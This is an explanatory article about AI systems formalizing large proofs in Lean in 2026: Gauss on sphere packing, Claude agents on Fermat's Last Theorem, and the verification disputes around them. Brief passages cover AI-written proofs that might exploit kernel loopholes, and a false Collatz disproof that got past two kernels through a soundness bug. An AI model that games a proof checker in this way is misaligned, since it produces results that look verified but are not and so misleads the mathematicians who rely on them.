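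Math, Inc. reports that the team expected the eight-dimensional proof to take another six months "with existing tools". The estimate doesn't appear in the team's own history or paper. If it is right, the project would have finished around mid-2026, well over two years after it began. The existing tools presumably included Aristotle and Claude, so six months is not an estimate of how long people would have needed without AI.

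No figure seems to exist for the hours people worked. Avigad describes "almost two years of creative work, scaffolding, and planning", but this is elapsed time. Five people working full-time from March 2024 to January 2026 would have put in more than nine work-years. The real total was probably much lower, because the main contributors were students and academics with other work to do, and Ma became less active in the autumn of 2024.

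## Gauss finishes dimension 8 and formalizes dimension 24, 2026

On 30 January 2026, three days after the packathon, Hariharan and Avigad met Jesse Han, the chief executive of Math, Inc., in Pittsburgh. Han asked for help with the 24-dimensional proof. According to the Sphere Packing Project, Hariharan suggested finishing the eight-dimensional proof first, and Han replied that Gauss had already done so. The maintainers began checking the code, and Gauss completed a 24-dimensional proof before they had finished.

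The team and Math, Inc. announced the eight-dimensional result on the Lean community's chat site on 23 February. Math, Inc.'s post about both dimensions was online by 2 March.

### What is known about Gauss

Gauss is an agent, meaning it uses a language model and tools to work through a long task without a person directing each step. An agent for Lean writes code, has Lean check it, reads the error messages and tries again. The kernel rejects bad proofs, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time. According to Math, Inc.'s launch announcement, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Introducing Gauss, an agent for autoformalization*, Gauss can work on its own for hours.

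*Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* (Poiroux, 2025) gives the fullest description of how people worked with Gauss, though it concerns an earlier project. Mathematicians gave Gauss a blueprint, and it started mainly with the lemmas that depend on no others. When it couldn't prove a statement, it finished with an analysis of what had gone wrong. If the step was too big, a mathematician added smaller ones in between. Other times, the blueprint was wrong or Gauss had mistranslated a statement into Lean.

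Jason Rute, who had worked on Flyspeck, gave a toy example of a bad translation:

```
theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num
```

Lean accepts this, but it treats the numbers as whole numbers unless told otherwise, and division of whole numbers rounds down. So 1/2 is 0 here, and the theorem is that 0 is less than 1, which is true but useless to anyone who needs the fraction. Poiroux confirmed that such mistakes had happened a few times. Gauss sometimes used the faulty lemma later, so people had to check the important statements themselves.

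Math, Inc. has published much less about how Gauss works. It hasn't named the language model behind Gauss, and Rute pointed out that nobody outside could tell whether the company had trained one or was using existing ones. Others in the 2025 discussion asked about training rewards and costs and got no answer there. Anthony Wang, who went to a talk by the company at MIT that month, found it "very light on technical details". When the eight-dimensional proof came out, someone asked in Hariharan's thread how long the run had taken and how far Gauss had split the work among parallel processes. Poiroux answered only the first part, and the public record doesn't show how much computing the five-day run used.

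By the end of March 2026 the company had also released an open-source tool, which Math, Inc.'s *Open Gauss* describes as an "orchestrator" for Lean projects. It lets several agents work with a set of instructions called lean4-skills, apparently the ones Freer wrote for Claude. The tool shows one way to organize such a system, but it isn't evidence of what Math, Inc. ran in January. The US defence research agency DARPA helped pay for Gauss's development.

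### The record before 2026

Math, Inc. measures its progress by the size of three formalizations: 3,500 lines in June 2025, 25,000 in September 2025 and about 200,000 in February 2026. The June formalization was of a theorem of Nicolaas de Bruijn. It seems to be the theorem about the abc conjecture, a statement about sums of whole numbers, whose formalization Rute credits to an earlier system, Trinity. Poiroux helped launch Math, Inc. only in late summer, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, so Gauss's predecessor probably produced the June formalization.

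The September entry is the strong prime number theorem. Near a large number x, roughly one whole number in every ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these proportions gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to x, and the strong theorem limits how far off the estimate can be:

|number of primes up to x − estimate| ≤ C·x·e^(−c√(ln x))

where C and c are positive constants. Math, Inc.'s *The strong Prime Number Theorem* gives the time to completion as three weeks. The result has about 1,100 theorems and definitions.

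People had prepared much of this too. Kontorovich and the mathematician Terence Tao were already leading a project to formalize the prime number theorem in Lean, and three of the seven files Poiroux lists were adapted from it. Math, Inc. changed a few statements to get the stronger error bound and had Gauss repair the proofs. Gauss wrote the other four files, which cover the complex analysis and the properties of the Riemann zeta function. Poiroux says the company did not train Gauss on the project's code.

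The blueprint was also unusually detailed. Adam Topaz, another Lean user, said that most of its lemmas would be implicit steps in an ordinary proof. One statement, about an antiderivative, needed a network of smaller lemmas before Gauss could prove it. Poiroux agreed that the blueprint was dense, but said that Gauss improved as the work went on and could take larger steps towards the end.

Rute estimated that the human project took about 18 months, compared with three weeks for Gauss. He gave little weight to the comparison because the human participants were learning Lean as they went, and people who had formalized the prime number theorem in other systems had probably done it faster. The three weeks also include the time mathematicians spent rewriting the blueprint whenever Gauss got stuck.

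Math, Inc. began working on sphere packing that autumn. At a meeting with the company, the project's maintainers learned that Gauss had already filled 30 of their sorries, including "a version of a contour integral they had been struggling with for months". Math, Inc. sent them some of these proofs and then went quiet. Poiroux told Scientific American that the company was too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss.

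### Five days on dimension 8

According to Poiroux, the company tested the new version on the eight-dimensional proof and was surprised when it formalized all of it. Since Han reported the result on 30 January, a five-day run must have started by about the 25th. So when volunteers met online on 27 January with the Poisson summation formula on their agenda, Gauss either was partway through the same proof or had already finished it.

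Gauss had the team's blueprint and 20,000 lines of Lean. Eric Wieser, a Lean developer, asked how much people had helped beyond that. Poiroux replied in Hariharan's thread that someone had asked Gauss to upgrade to a newer version of Lean, reorganize the files into Lean's module system, and correct the team's tactic for complex numbers. Nobody told it how to do these things. Unlike in the prime number project, the company gave Gauss no mathematical hints and did not change the blueprint. Poiroux did one job by hand, reconciling Gauss's code with changes the team had made in the meantime, and took the blame for some mistakes in that work.

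Wieser also asked for a record of the changes. Poiroux would share only the starting version, so outsiders can't see how long Gauss spent on each lemma or how many attempts it discarded.

The five days cover the time from the start to the first sorry-free proof. They exclude the two months or so that Math, Inc. spent improving Gauss, and the later cleanup. The first complete version had about 80,000 lines, which a second pass reduced to 60,000. Hariharan and colleagues report that writing the proof was easier than shortening it.

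To finish the proof, Gauss had to prove or find a way around everything still missing in January, from the Poisson summation formula to the two inequalities. It didn't have to define the main objects. When Buzzard asked whether Gauss had written any of the key definitions, Birkbeck thought that people had written them all. He had OpenAI's Codex list the new definitions in Gauss's code. It found 161, and those he looked at were mostly small conveniences, such as a name for the complex numbers with positive real part.

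### The contour that had held up the team

Twelve minutes after Hariharan opened the thread, Thomas Browning asked what had happened with the "annoyingly shaped contour". The team needed this step for the eigenfunction property, and it is the clearest example of what Gauss did where people had got stuck.

The team's rectangular paths no longer matched after the Fourier transform, so the formalization required a proof that a function has the same integral along two paths from 1 to i. One path consists of two arcs that meet at (1 + i)/2, and the other goes straight up to 1 + i and then straight across to i.

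Hariharan had considered approximating the curved path with staircases. Gauss found a different way, which Hariharan and colleagues describe as a "wedge-set deformation based on the Poincaré lemma".

The lemma is about when a function has an antiderivative. Suppose that f is differentiable in the complex sense on a convex region, which is one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Pick a point p in the region, and let F(z) be the integral of f along the straight line from p to z. Then F′ = f, so for any path in the region from a to b,

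integral of f along the path = F(b) − F(a)

The right-hand side depends only on the two endpoints. For example, if f(z) = z, then F(z) can be z²/2, and the integral from 1 to i is (i² − 1²)/2 = −1 along the arcs, the straight lines or any other path. This removes the need for the staircases and for a description of the area between the two paths.

What remains is to find a convex region that holds both paths and avoids the real line, where the modular forms have no values. A wedge will do. Take all the points x + iy with

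x ≤ 1 and x + y ≥ 1

This is a wedge with its corner at 1, between the vertical line up from 1 and the line from 1 through i. The straight path runs along its edge and then across it. The arcs also lie inside it, because x + y is at least 1 on them. The wedge meets the real line only at its corner.

Both paths start at that corner, so the lemma doesn't quite apply. But one can start each path slightly above 1, join the two starting points with a short line, and then let them move down towards the corner. This works if the function being integrated shrinks to zero there. For the +1 eigenfunction, that function is

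φ₀(−1/(z − 1)) · (z − 1)² · e^(πi|x|²z)

where |x| is again a distance in eight-dimensional space. As z approaches 1 inside the wedge, −1/(z − 1) moves far up the complex plane, where φ₀ is close to zero. At a distance of 0.1 from the corner, the whole expression is already smaller than 10⁻¹⁵. The shape of the wedge matters here, because it forces z to approach the corner at an angle of at least 45 degrees to the real line. A point that crept in along the real line could keep −1/(z − 1) low down, where φ₀ needn't be small.

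Gauss needed an argument of this kind twice, once for each eigenfunction, and replaced the team's two unfinished files with folders of code. Gauss proved the result only for the shapes that the theorem requires, but Hariharan and colleagues want a version for a wider class of paths.

Gauss may not have solved this problem within the five days. An earlier version had dealt with the contour integral in the autumn, which may have been part of the same difficulty, and Math, Inc. hadn't sent the project everything it had proved by then. So the company may have had a partial proof before the final run began.

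### A theorem that the proof didn't need

Some of Gauss's output was unrelated to sphere packing, such as a general theorem about modular forms that the team had included in the blueprint because it followed naturally from the rest.

E₄ and E₆ follow simple rules when z becomes z + 1 or −1/z. Viazovska's theta functions follow such rules only for some combinations of these two moves. The first, for instance, changes when z becomes z + 1 but not when z becomes z + 2. Number theorists study many functions like this. The theorem is that, for each weight and each set of allowed combinations, all such functions are sums of multiples of a finite number of basic ones, as long as the allowed combinations make up a large enough share of the total (in technical terms, a subgroup of finite index).

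The team had already proved this for functions that satisfy all the rules. The standard way to extend the result is to multiply a function by all its transformed versions. The product satisfies all the rules, so the earlier theorem applies to it and limits how many coefficients are needed to determine the original function.

Gauss removed this theorem when shortening its code, presumably because nothing in the main proof used it. Birkbeck mentioned in Hariharan's thread that the team wanted it in Mathlib eventually, and Poiroux put it back within the hour.

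### Dimension 24 in two weeks

Gauss had no blueprint for the 24-dimensional proof. "In this case, we only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else," Poiroux told Scientific American. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), which surveys several such systems, draws the same distinction between the two runs. Math, Inc. says Gauss searched the literature on its own when it needed to, but the company doesn't list what Gauss found.

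Gauss turned the 17-page paper by Cohn and colleagues into about 120,000 lines of Lean, or about 7,000 per page. Many of these lines must supply background that the paper takes from elsewhere or leaves to the reader. A blueprint would have spelled out that background.

Math, Inc. and EPFL both say the run took two weeks. But Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who works with Math, Inc., writes in the abstract of his talk *Scaling up autoformalization* (Lichtman, 2026) that Gauss formalized dimension 24 in the week after dimension 8. Two weeks is better supported, and it fits Math, Inc.'s description of the work as a whole as a "three-week effort".

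"Only the paper" must mean that Gauss received no other description of the proof, because Gauss could also use the eight-dimensional code as a library. Avigad writes that the 24-dimensional result "builds on the 8-dimensional result", although the team gave no further help. Math, Inc. counts the new code as an addition to the existing formalization.

Gauss could reuse much of that library. The team had defined packings, their density and the best possible density for any number of dimensions, so Gauss could state most of the new theorem by replacing 8 with 24. The Cohn-Elkies bound also holds in every dimension. The new magic function uses the same Eisenstein series, theta functions and discriminant, and the same arrangement of paths ending at −1, 0, 1 and i. The proof repeats the contour step with a different function inside the integral.

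Other parts were new. The Leech lattice is harder to write down than E8, since its usual construction starts from an error-correcting code with 4,096 codewords. Gauss needed the lattice's density and the shortest distance between its points. The two eigenfunctions have different formulas than in dimension 8, and there is a third inequality to prove. Math, Inc. does not say in its account whether Gauss followed the paper's computer calculation for the inequalities or Lee's later algebraic proofs. If Gauss found Lee's paper in one of its searches, it had a much easier proof to follow than the one in the paper it was given.

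None of these accounts gives a figure for how much earlier code Gauss reused. The 120,000 lines include only what Gauss added, not what it took from the earlier code. Tracing every lemma that the 24-dimensional theorem depends on would show the extent of the reuse. The two-week formalization did benefit from the team's earlier work and from the 40,000 or more lines that Gauss had just added to it.

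### Which line count is which

The published figures look inconsistent because they describe different stages and different parts of the code.

| Lines | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | dimension 8, before Gauss's final run | Hariharan and colleagues |
| 80,000 | dimension 8, first sorry-free version | Hariharan and colleagues |
| 60,000 | dimension 8, after shortening | Hariharan and colleagues |
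| 70,000 | the formalization before dimension 24 was added | Math, Inc. |
| 120,000 | dimension 24 alone | Scientific American |
| 500,000 | the formalization at its largest | Math, Inc. |
| 200,000 | both dimensions, as released | Math, Inc. |

The 70,000 figure probably counts the eight-dimensional code at some point between its 80,000-line and 60,000-line versions. During those weeks, the total fell as Gauss shortened the proofs and rose when Poiroux restored the theorem about modular forms. Adding 120,000 to any of these three counts gives between 180,000 and 200,000, so the exact starting point hardly matters. EPFL attributes more than 200,000 lines to dimension 24 alone, but that looks like the total for both dimensions.

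The code was never public at its peak of 500,000 lines. If the eight-dimensional part was no larger than 80,000 lines then, the 24-dimensional part must have reached about 420,000, or three and a half times its final size. Gauss shortened the code itself, and Math, Inc. doesn't state whether the two weeks include that work.

In his abstract, Lichtman also claims that Gauss has increased its code generation by "three orders of magnitude in the past year", or a thousandfold. The project sizes don't support this. They grew from 3,500 lines to 200,000, a factor of 57, and even the unreleased peak is only about 140 times the size of the first project. Gauss's daily output rose about tenfold, from about 1,200 lines for the prime number theorem, with people rewriting the blueprint as it went, to about 12,000 for dimension 8.

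## What was verified and what remained to be done

Lean had already accepted Gauss's eight-dimensional proof when the maintainers first saw it. According to the Sphere Packing Project, they ran their own checks before agreeing to a joint announcement. They confirmed that Gauss hadn't altered any of their definitions and that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms, and they looked briefly for metaprogramming hacks. Lean lets users write code that extends Lean itself, for example to create new tactics, but someone could also use such code to add a theorem that the kernel never checked. David Renshaw, an engineer at the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, inspected the code by hand and ran it through lean4checker, a tool that sends finished proofs back to the kernel.

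The verified result could still be wrong if the formal statement didn't mean what people thought it did, or if the proof assistant's kernel had a bug.

### Reading the statement

To confirm that the formalized eight-dimensional theorem is the one Viazovska proved, someone has to read a few dozen lines defining a packing, its balls, its density, the best density and the E8 packing. These lines rely on Mathlib's definitions of basic notions such as volume, which many other projects also use.

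A small slip in those lines could make the theorem worthless. For example, the radius of each ball should be half the minimum distance between centres. Hariharan and colleagues omit the half from the formula in their paper but include it in their Lean definition. If the Lean definition had omitted it too, the balls around the points of E8 would have radius √2. Every point of eight-dimensional space is within distance 1 of a point of E8, so these balls would overlap and cover the whole space, giving E8 a density of 1. No density can exceed 1, so E8 would be trivially optimal, and Lean would accept a short proof of the theorem.

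One way to catch such slips is to prove familiar facts about the definitions, as the Flyspeck team did for π. A Lean proof that the E8 packing has density π⁴/384 would rule out this slip.

In 24 dimensions, Gauss had only the paper to work from, so it presumably wrote the definition of the Leech lattice itself. People need to check that definition too, but a mistake in it would probably do less harm. If the theorem has the same form as in dimension 8, it equates the density of the packing Gauss defined with the best possible density. If Gauss had defined a less dense packing, the theorem would be false, and the kernel should have rejected any proof of it.

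### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Many readers wanted to know what the code proved. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard answers with four questions to ask about any Lean project, especially one written by AI.

The first thing to check is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove it, so this mistake would come to light. A wrong statement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because someone could prove it and the mistake might go unnoticed.

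Sometimes the code doesn't state the main result. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among OpenAI's papers. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved more.

Checking the statement can also be a large job. In a recent formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement needs about 5,600 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who had checked them all, and he considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The argument about the Leech lattice above is a small example of the same reasoning. The sphere-packing definitions, however, are short enough for one person to read in an afternoon, and people wrote the ones for dimension 8.

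The next step is to compile the code, which can be difficult for very large projects but shouldn't be for sphere packing. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes the last two questions as "does the code prove the theorem as stated?" and "does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?"

A tool called Comparator helps answer the third question. The user supplies one file that states the theorem, with a sorry in place of the proof, and another with the full proof. Comparator checks that both files state the same theorem and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. The example on Reservoir, Lean's package index, permits the three usual axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets users treat equivalent objects as equal, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. The third is the axiom of choice, which mathematicians use routinely.

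The Lean Language Reference recommends Comparator for any proof that might be "malicious". The manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs among these, because an AI system might exploit a loophole even if nobody intended it to. The maintainers' account mentions lean4checker but not Comparator.

Terence Tao helped set up a public registry for formal proofs that makes these checks routine. Tao (2026) announced in *Palomar* on 18 August that the registry was open for submissions. Each entry needs a short file with the formal statement, a file with the proof and a description in ordinary language. Comparator checks the proof against the formal statement, and a language model checks whether the description appears to match. For dimension 8, the short file would contain the definitions discussed above and the one-line theorem, so a reader could skip the other 60,000 lines. The language model's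 check is less reliable than Comparator's because its result may vary between runs. Tao stresses that Palomar is not a peer-reviewed journal and its checks fall well short of a human review for accuracy and interest.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Buzzard's fourth question had become urgent in the summer. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, written with the help of AI. It contained no sorries, and it was accepted by both Lean and nanoda, a kernel that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language.

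The disproof was wrong. It exploited a bug in how Lean's kernel handled inductive types, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026). A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a natural number is either 0 or one more than another natural number. In a nested type, a member can contain a structure, such as a list, that holds other members. For example, a family tree can consist of a person and a list of smaller family trees.

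The kernel creates an auxiliary type to handle the inner structure. Any parameter that the structure's parts didn't use disappeared from this type, and the kernel never checked what the user had put there. A user could put an invalid expression there and prove a contradiction, from which every statement follows, including the claim that the Collatz conjecture is false.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The Lean team posted a fix an hour later. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but the version that accepted the disproof had a different one, which Bailey's project had fixed a week earlier. Kumar's proof was built so that the old nanoda would also let through the expression that Lean never checked. Comparator didn't protect against this either, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), because it relied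 on the same kernel.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that the episode undermines the case for independent checkers. The creator of Isabelle, he knows of no case in which such a checker caught an error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compares using one to towing a spare car everywhere, only for it to break down along with the first. But two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialized in security had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught them all, which shows that a second kernel can help. These mistakes were found in a deliberate search, though, so Paulson's remark about errors in ordinary use still stands.

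The Lean team has since made it much easier to check proofs with more than one kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how, by October, one command could recheck a project with four additional kernels. Claude, closely supervised by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner, wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from set theory, so con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche like the one behind the Collatz disproof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have mistakes, so Breitner also had AI translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler.

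It is unclear whether anyone has rechecked the sphere-packing proofs since the bug became known. De Moura doesn't mention them in his posts, and the checks the maintainers describe took place months earlier, when the kernel presumably still had the bug. Lean4checker would not have found the bug because it uses the same kernel.

Even so, the proofs are very unlikely to depend on the bug. Exploiting it required metaprogramming to send a strange definition directly to the kernel, because the part of Lean that normally processes a user's code would have rejected the definition. The maintainers had looked for metaprogramming hacks, though only briefly. Gauss would also have had to discover the bug by itself six months before anyone reported it. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to.

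A recheck would also be quick. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, which has 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, so 200,000 more lines should take minutes at most. The main obstacle may be the age of the code. Gauss wrote the eight-dimensional proof for Lean 4.28, and Lean 4.35 introduced the new command, so someone might have to update the code first.

### The code that Gauss wrote

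A proof can pass all these tests and still be hard to read or reuse. Hariharan and colleagues found that the quality of Gauss's code varied greatly. Some proofs were very complex and ran to hundreds of lines, which made them slow to compile and hard to repair. Others established facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. Gauss often repeated the same few steps in different places instead of putting them in a lemma and citing it, as a person would have done.

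Gauss also proved results that Mathlib already contained. For example, Mathlib has a formula for the Fourier transform of a bell curve of any width, but Gauss proved the result again for the particular widths it needed.

Gauss also introduced many small definitions. The 161 that Codex found include this one, for a function that appears in the integrals:

weight(u, z) = e^(πiuz)

A definition can make a long formula easier to read by giving it a shorter name. Lean users normally also prove lemmas about the definition, for instance that the function is never zero, so that later proofs can cite the lemmas and ignore the formula. Buzzard pointed out in Hariharan's thread that without these lemmas, the only way to prove anything about the function is to replace its name with the formula again. He wrote that definitions without lemmas are "in some sense making your life worse", though they may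 help with organization. Birkbeck replied that constantly replacing names with formulas may not be a problem for an AI system.

Birkbeck did find one definition with supporting lemmas, for the "cusp width". This is the distance z must move sideways before a function repeats. The width is 2 for the theta function that changes when z becomes z + 1 but not when z becomes z + 2. Mathlib already had a more general version, which covers symmetries described by matrices of real numbers, while Gauss's covers only matrices of whole numbers. Birkbeck thinks AI systems have difficulty proving more than their current goal requires.

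Hariharan and colleagues found the proof easier to generate than to clean up, probably because an AI system can use the kernel to check immediately whether a proof works, but no program can check whether a lemma is general enough or a definition will be convenient for the next project. They conclude that the next frontier is producing formal proofs in "high-quality reusable code".

The amount of code also makes it hard to tell which proof Gauss wrote. When Hariharan and colleagues wrote their paper, they were still investigating how closely Gauss had followed the blueprint and said they might replace some of its proofs.

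In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish finding any formal proof of a correctly stated theorem, using a written proof as a guide, from translating the written proof faithfully. People often confuse these two goals. An AI system that aims only for the first may replace a faulty step with one that works. Lean will accept the result, and readers may wrongly conclude that the written proof was correct.

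They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers all possible texts, so experts may still be able to compare one 25-page paper with its formal version. For sphere packing, Gauss achieved the first goal, but the comparison needed for the second was unfinished.

### The dispute

When Math, Inc. stopped sending proofs in late 2025, the maintainers assumed it had lost interest, and volunteers kept working on the missing parts through January. The maintainers write that it would be "a colossal understatement" to say that Han's news on 30 January shocked them. Hariharan told Scientific American that AI is "disruptive" and that the team had planned to base a student's undergraduate thesis on part of the formalization.

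Avigad accuses the company of "choosing to work in secret" and of using its computing power to get a "splashy result". He repeats the mathematician Matthew Ballard's description of it as a "drive-by proving". Avigad is Hariharan's doctoral supervisor, so he isn't neutral, but the maintainers' account of the events matches his.

The team worried that the company's announcement might present their two years of work as a success for AI alone, which concerned them because most members were early in their careers. They also worried that if the company declared the project finished, nobody would have much reason to turn the code into the library that the team had set out to build. Mathematicians get much more credit for proving a theorem first than for tidying up the proof afterwards. Avigad considered this second worry more serious.

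Math, Inc. had some points in its favour. The code was public, and at the December workshop Hariharan and Viazovska had openly invited AI companies to get involved. By Poiroux's account, the company went quiet because it was short of staff, and the complete proof surprised it too. It told the team about the result before announcing it and gave the maintainers time to check the code. But the team had invited companies to join a shared project, and with a short message in December, Math, Inc. could have told the volunteers that someone else might be about to finish their work.

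Poiroux has acknowledged this. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," he told Scientific American. He said he understood why the company might have seemed to have deliberately hidden its progress, and promised it would be more careful.

Math, Inc. and the team now work together. Avigad reports that the company cooperated on the wording of the announcements so that the team got appropriate credit. Math, Inc. (2026) promised to help keep the code "usable and maintainable", and Poiroux is a co-author of the team's paper. In March, Avigad described the Lean community as "cautiously optimistic", and added that one could also say the organizers were making the best of a bad situation.

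### What an untidy proof is good for

Avigad called the formalization "close to worthless" on its own, which assumes that its value lies in what people learn from it and what they can reuse. Gauss's run gave the team neither directly.

A common reply is that the contents of a formal proof hardly matter. In *We have proof automation now*, Langley (2026) writes of a proof that once the statement is correct, "only its existence matters", at least in theory. Langley is writing about proofs that software works correctly, and gives two exceptions. A complicated enough proof can use up a computer's memory, and a proof's structure matters because people have to repair it when something it depends on changes. Mathematical proofs need such repairs too, because Lean and Mathlib change constantly, but their structure matters less if AI systems can make the repairs.

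For some theorems, certainty is the main reason to formalize the proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values mathematics above all for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability". After the referees gave up on checking his proof of the Kepler conjecture, even an ugly formal proof would have been very valuable. Viazovska's proofs had less need of formal checking, since specialists had read and accepted them.

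A complete proof is also a good starting point for tidying the code. Before Gauss's run, the team couldn't be sure that its definitions fitted together or that the blueprint had no gaps. Now people can replace one lemma at a time, and the kernel will immediately check whether the whole proof still works. Gauss built the 24-dimensional formalization on the eight-dimensional code within weeks, which suggests that untidy code can be reused. But the two proofs are unusually similar, and an AI system reused the code, not a person. A person looking for a general theorem about path integrals would have found much less to use.

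### From verification to "canonisation"

In *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, an August talk at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai, Hariharan (2026) distinguished verifying a result from "canonising" it. He called the sphere-packing project an example of "canonising a verification". In those terms, Gauss supplied the verification, and canonising it seems to mean making the proof a lasting part of the shared library.

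The maintainers had already written in their account of the project that they wanted to shorten the code, reorganize it, make its lemmas more general and divide it into parts that other people could use. They praised the code's quality given its scale, but it didn't yet meet their standards, which they said were a little less strict than Mathlib's. They invited volunteers to help at the weekly packathons. Renshaw suggested that the project's leaders also write a commentary on the proof, as chess experts had done for the games of the AI system AlphaZero.

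At first, the team kept Gauss's code separate from its own. On 26 February, three days after the announcement, Martin Dvořák found that the proof of the main theorem in the project's main code was still a sorry. Birkbeck pointed him to the proposed change containing Gauss's version. Hariharan and colleagues later called that version an "archived artifact" and said they were still bringing the code up to Mathlib's standards.

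The cleanup was still going on in the autumn. On 8 September, Lee (2026) called the sphere-packing project "ongoing" in *(auto)formalization, but why*. A month later, Hales listed it among the formalizations completed that year. Both descriptions are fair, because Lee meant the library project and Hales meant the verified theorem. As of early December, the team doesn't seem to have announced that the cleanup was finished or published a figure for how much of Gauss's code it had revised.

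## Other large proofs formalized by machine in 2026

Gauss built on people's earlier work in each of its large runs, from the strong prime number theorem to sphere packing in dimension 24. It might have been much slower on a proof with less preparation. Later in 2026, other AI systems formalized several such proofs, some of them far longer than Viazovska's.

These projects can't show what Gauss would have done in January without its head start, because AI models improved so much during the year. But one large project from January is described in a preprint by Josef Urban, a member of the Flyspeck team. In two weeks, an AI system wrote 130,000 lines of formal topology, covering large parts of a standard textbook. Hales lists the preprint among the milestones of autoformalization. The system used a proof assistant based on set theory, so it couldn't draw on Mathlib, but textbooks spell out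 their proofs more fully than research papers, which makes them easier to formalize. In May, a group at Meta used AI to formalize a large part of 26 textbooks.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that agents running its model Claude had written a complete proof in Lean. The run took eleven days, from 7 to 17 August.

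Like Viazovska's proofs, this one uses modular forms, but in a very different way. It is enough to consider exponents p that are prime and at least 5, because the other cases have older proofs. If aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, one can write down the equation

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

which describes a "Frey curve". Wiles's argument shows that this curve is modular, meaning that the coefficients of some modular form of weight 2 record how many solutions the equation has modulo each prime. For nearly every prime ℓ, the coefficient of q^ℓ is ℓ minus the number of solutions.

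A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then gives a second form of weight 2, whose coefficients match those of the first modulo p. This second form must satisfy more of the rules for z + 1 and −1/z than the first does, so many that the only function with the right properties is zero everywhere. This contradicts Ribet's theorem, so Fermat's equation has no solution.

The argument also needs deep theorems by Barry Mazur and by Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell. Mathlib didn't contain any of these results, so the agents had to prove the cases they needed.

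### How the agents kept track of the proof

Claude's first attempts failed after some early success. The agents lost track of the state of the project and, according to DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, duplicated each other's work. The attempts still supplied about 7 per cent of the final proof, not counting boilerplate. That is roughly 700,000 lines, more than three times as many as both sphere-packing proofs together. The eleven days don't seem to include these attempts.

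Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also has a group at Columbia, then moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform he had built with colleagues there. Prove2Me divides a proof into "cards", each with a single theorem. As in a blueprint with sorries, an agent can prove a theorem before anyone has proved the lemmas it depends on. The platform marks the theorem as proved only once those lemmas have proofs too.

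The agents wrote the statements as well as the proofs. Each card also has a description in ordinary language, so agents could search for results to reuse.

An agent that writes its own lemmas can write a false one, and other agents could then waste days trying to prove it. The agents therefore usually checked a statement before starting on its proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the last day one agent approved a false lemma, but another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about.

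The agents greatly overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of 11 August, they planned one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. Five days later, a step they had expected to take weeks took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because one of them had already proved the hard part in another form.

The agents produced about six billion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) and 13 million lines of Lean. That is more than 450 tokens per line, far more than a typical line contains, so most of the output must have gone into reasoning, checking and failed attempts.

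People wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. They occasionally encouraged the agents or told them what to work on next, for example "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon."

### The human work behind the eleven days

The agents relied on Mathlib and on a 154-page account of a simplified version of Wiles's proof, which Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor had published in 1995. They also adapted 106 Lean files from two human projects. One was Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial College London to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. The other, which Chris Birkbeck of the sphere-packing team had worked on, had proved the theorem for a special class of exponents.

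These files make up less than 0.2 per cent of the more than 60,000 in the finished proof. They probably matter out of proportion to their number, because they include part of the machinery for Wiles's own argument. The opening steps also follow the Imperial project's blueprint. Even so, the agents had much less to build on than Gauss did in dimension 8, where the team's 20,000 lines made up at least a quarter of the finished code.

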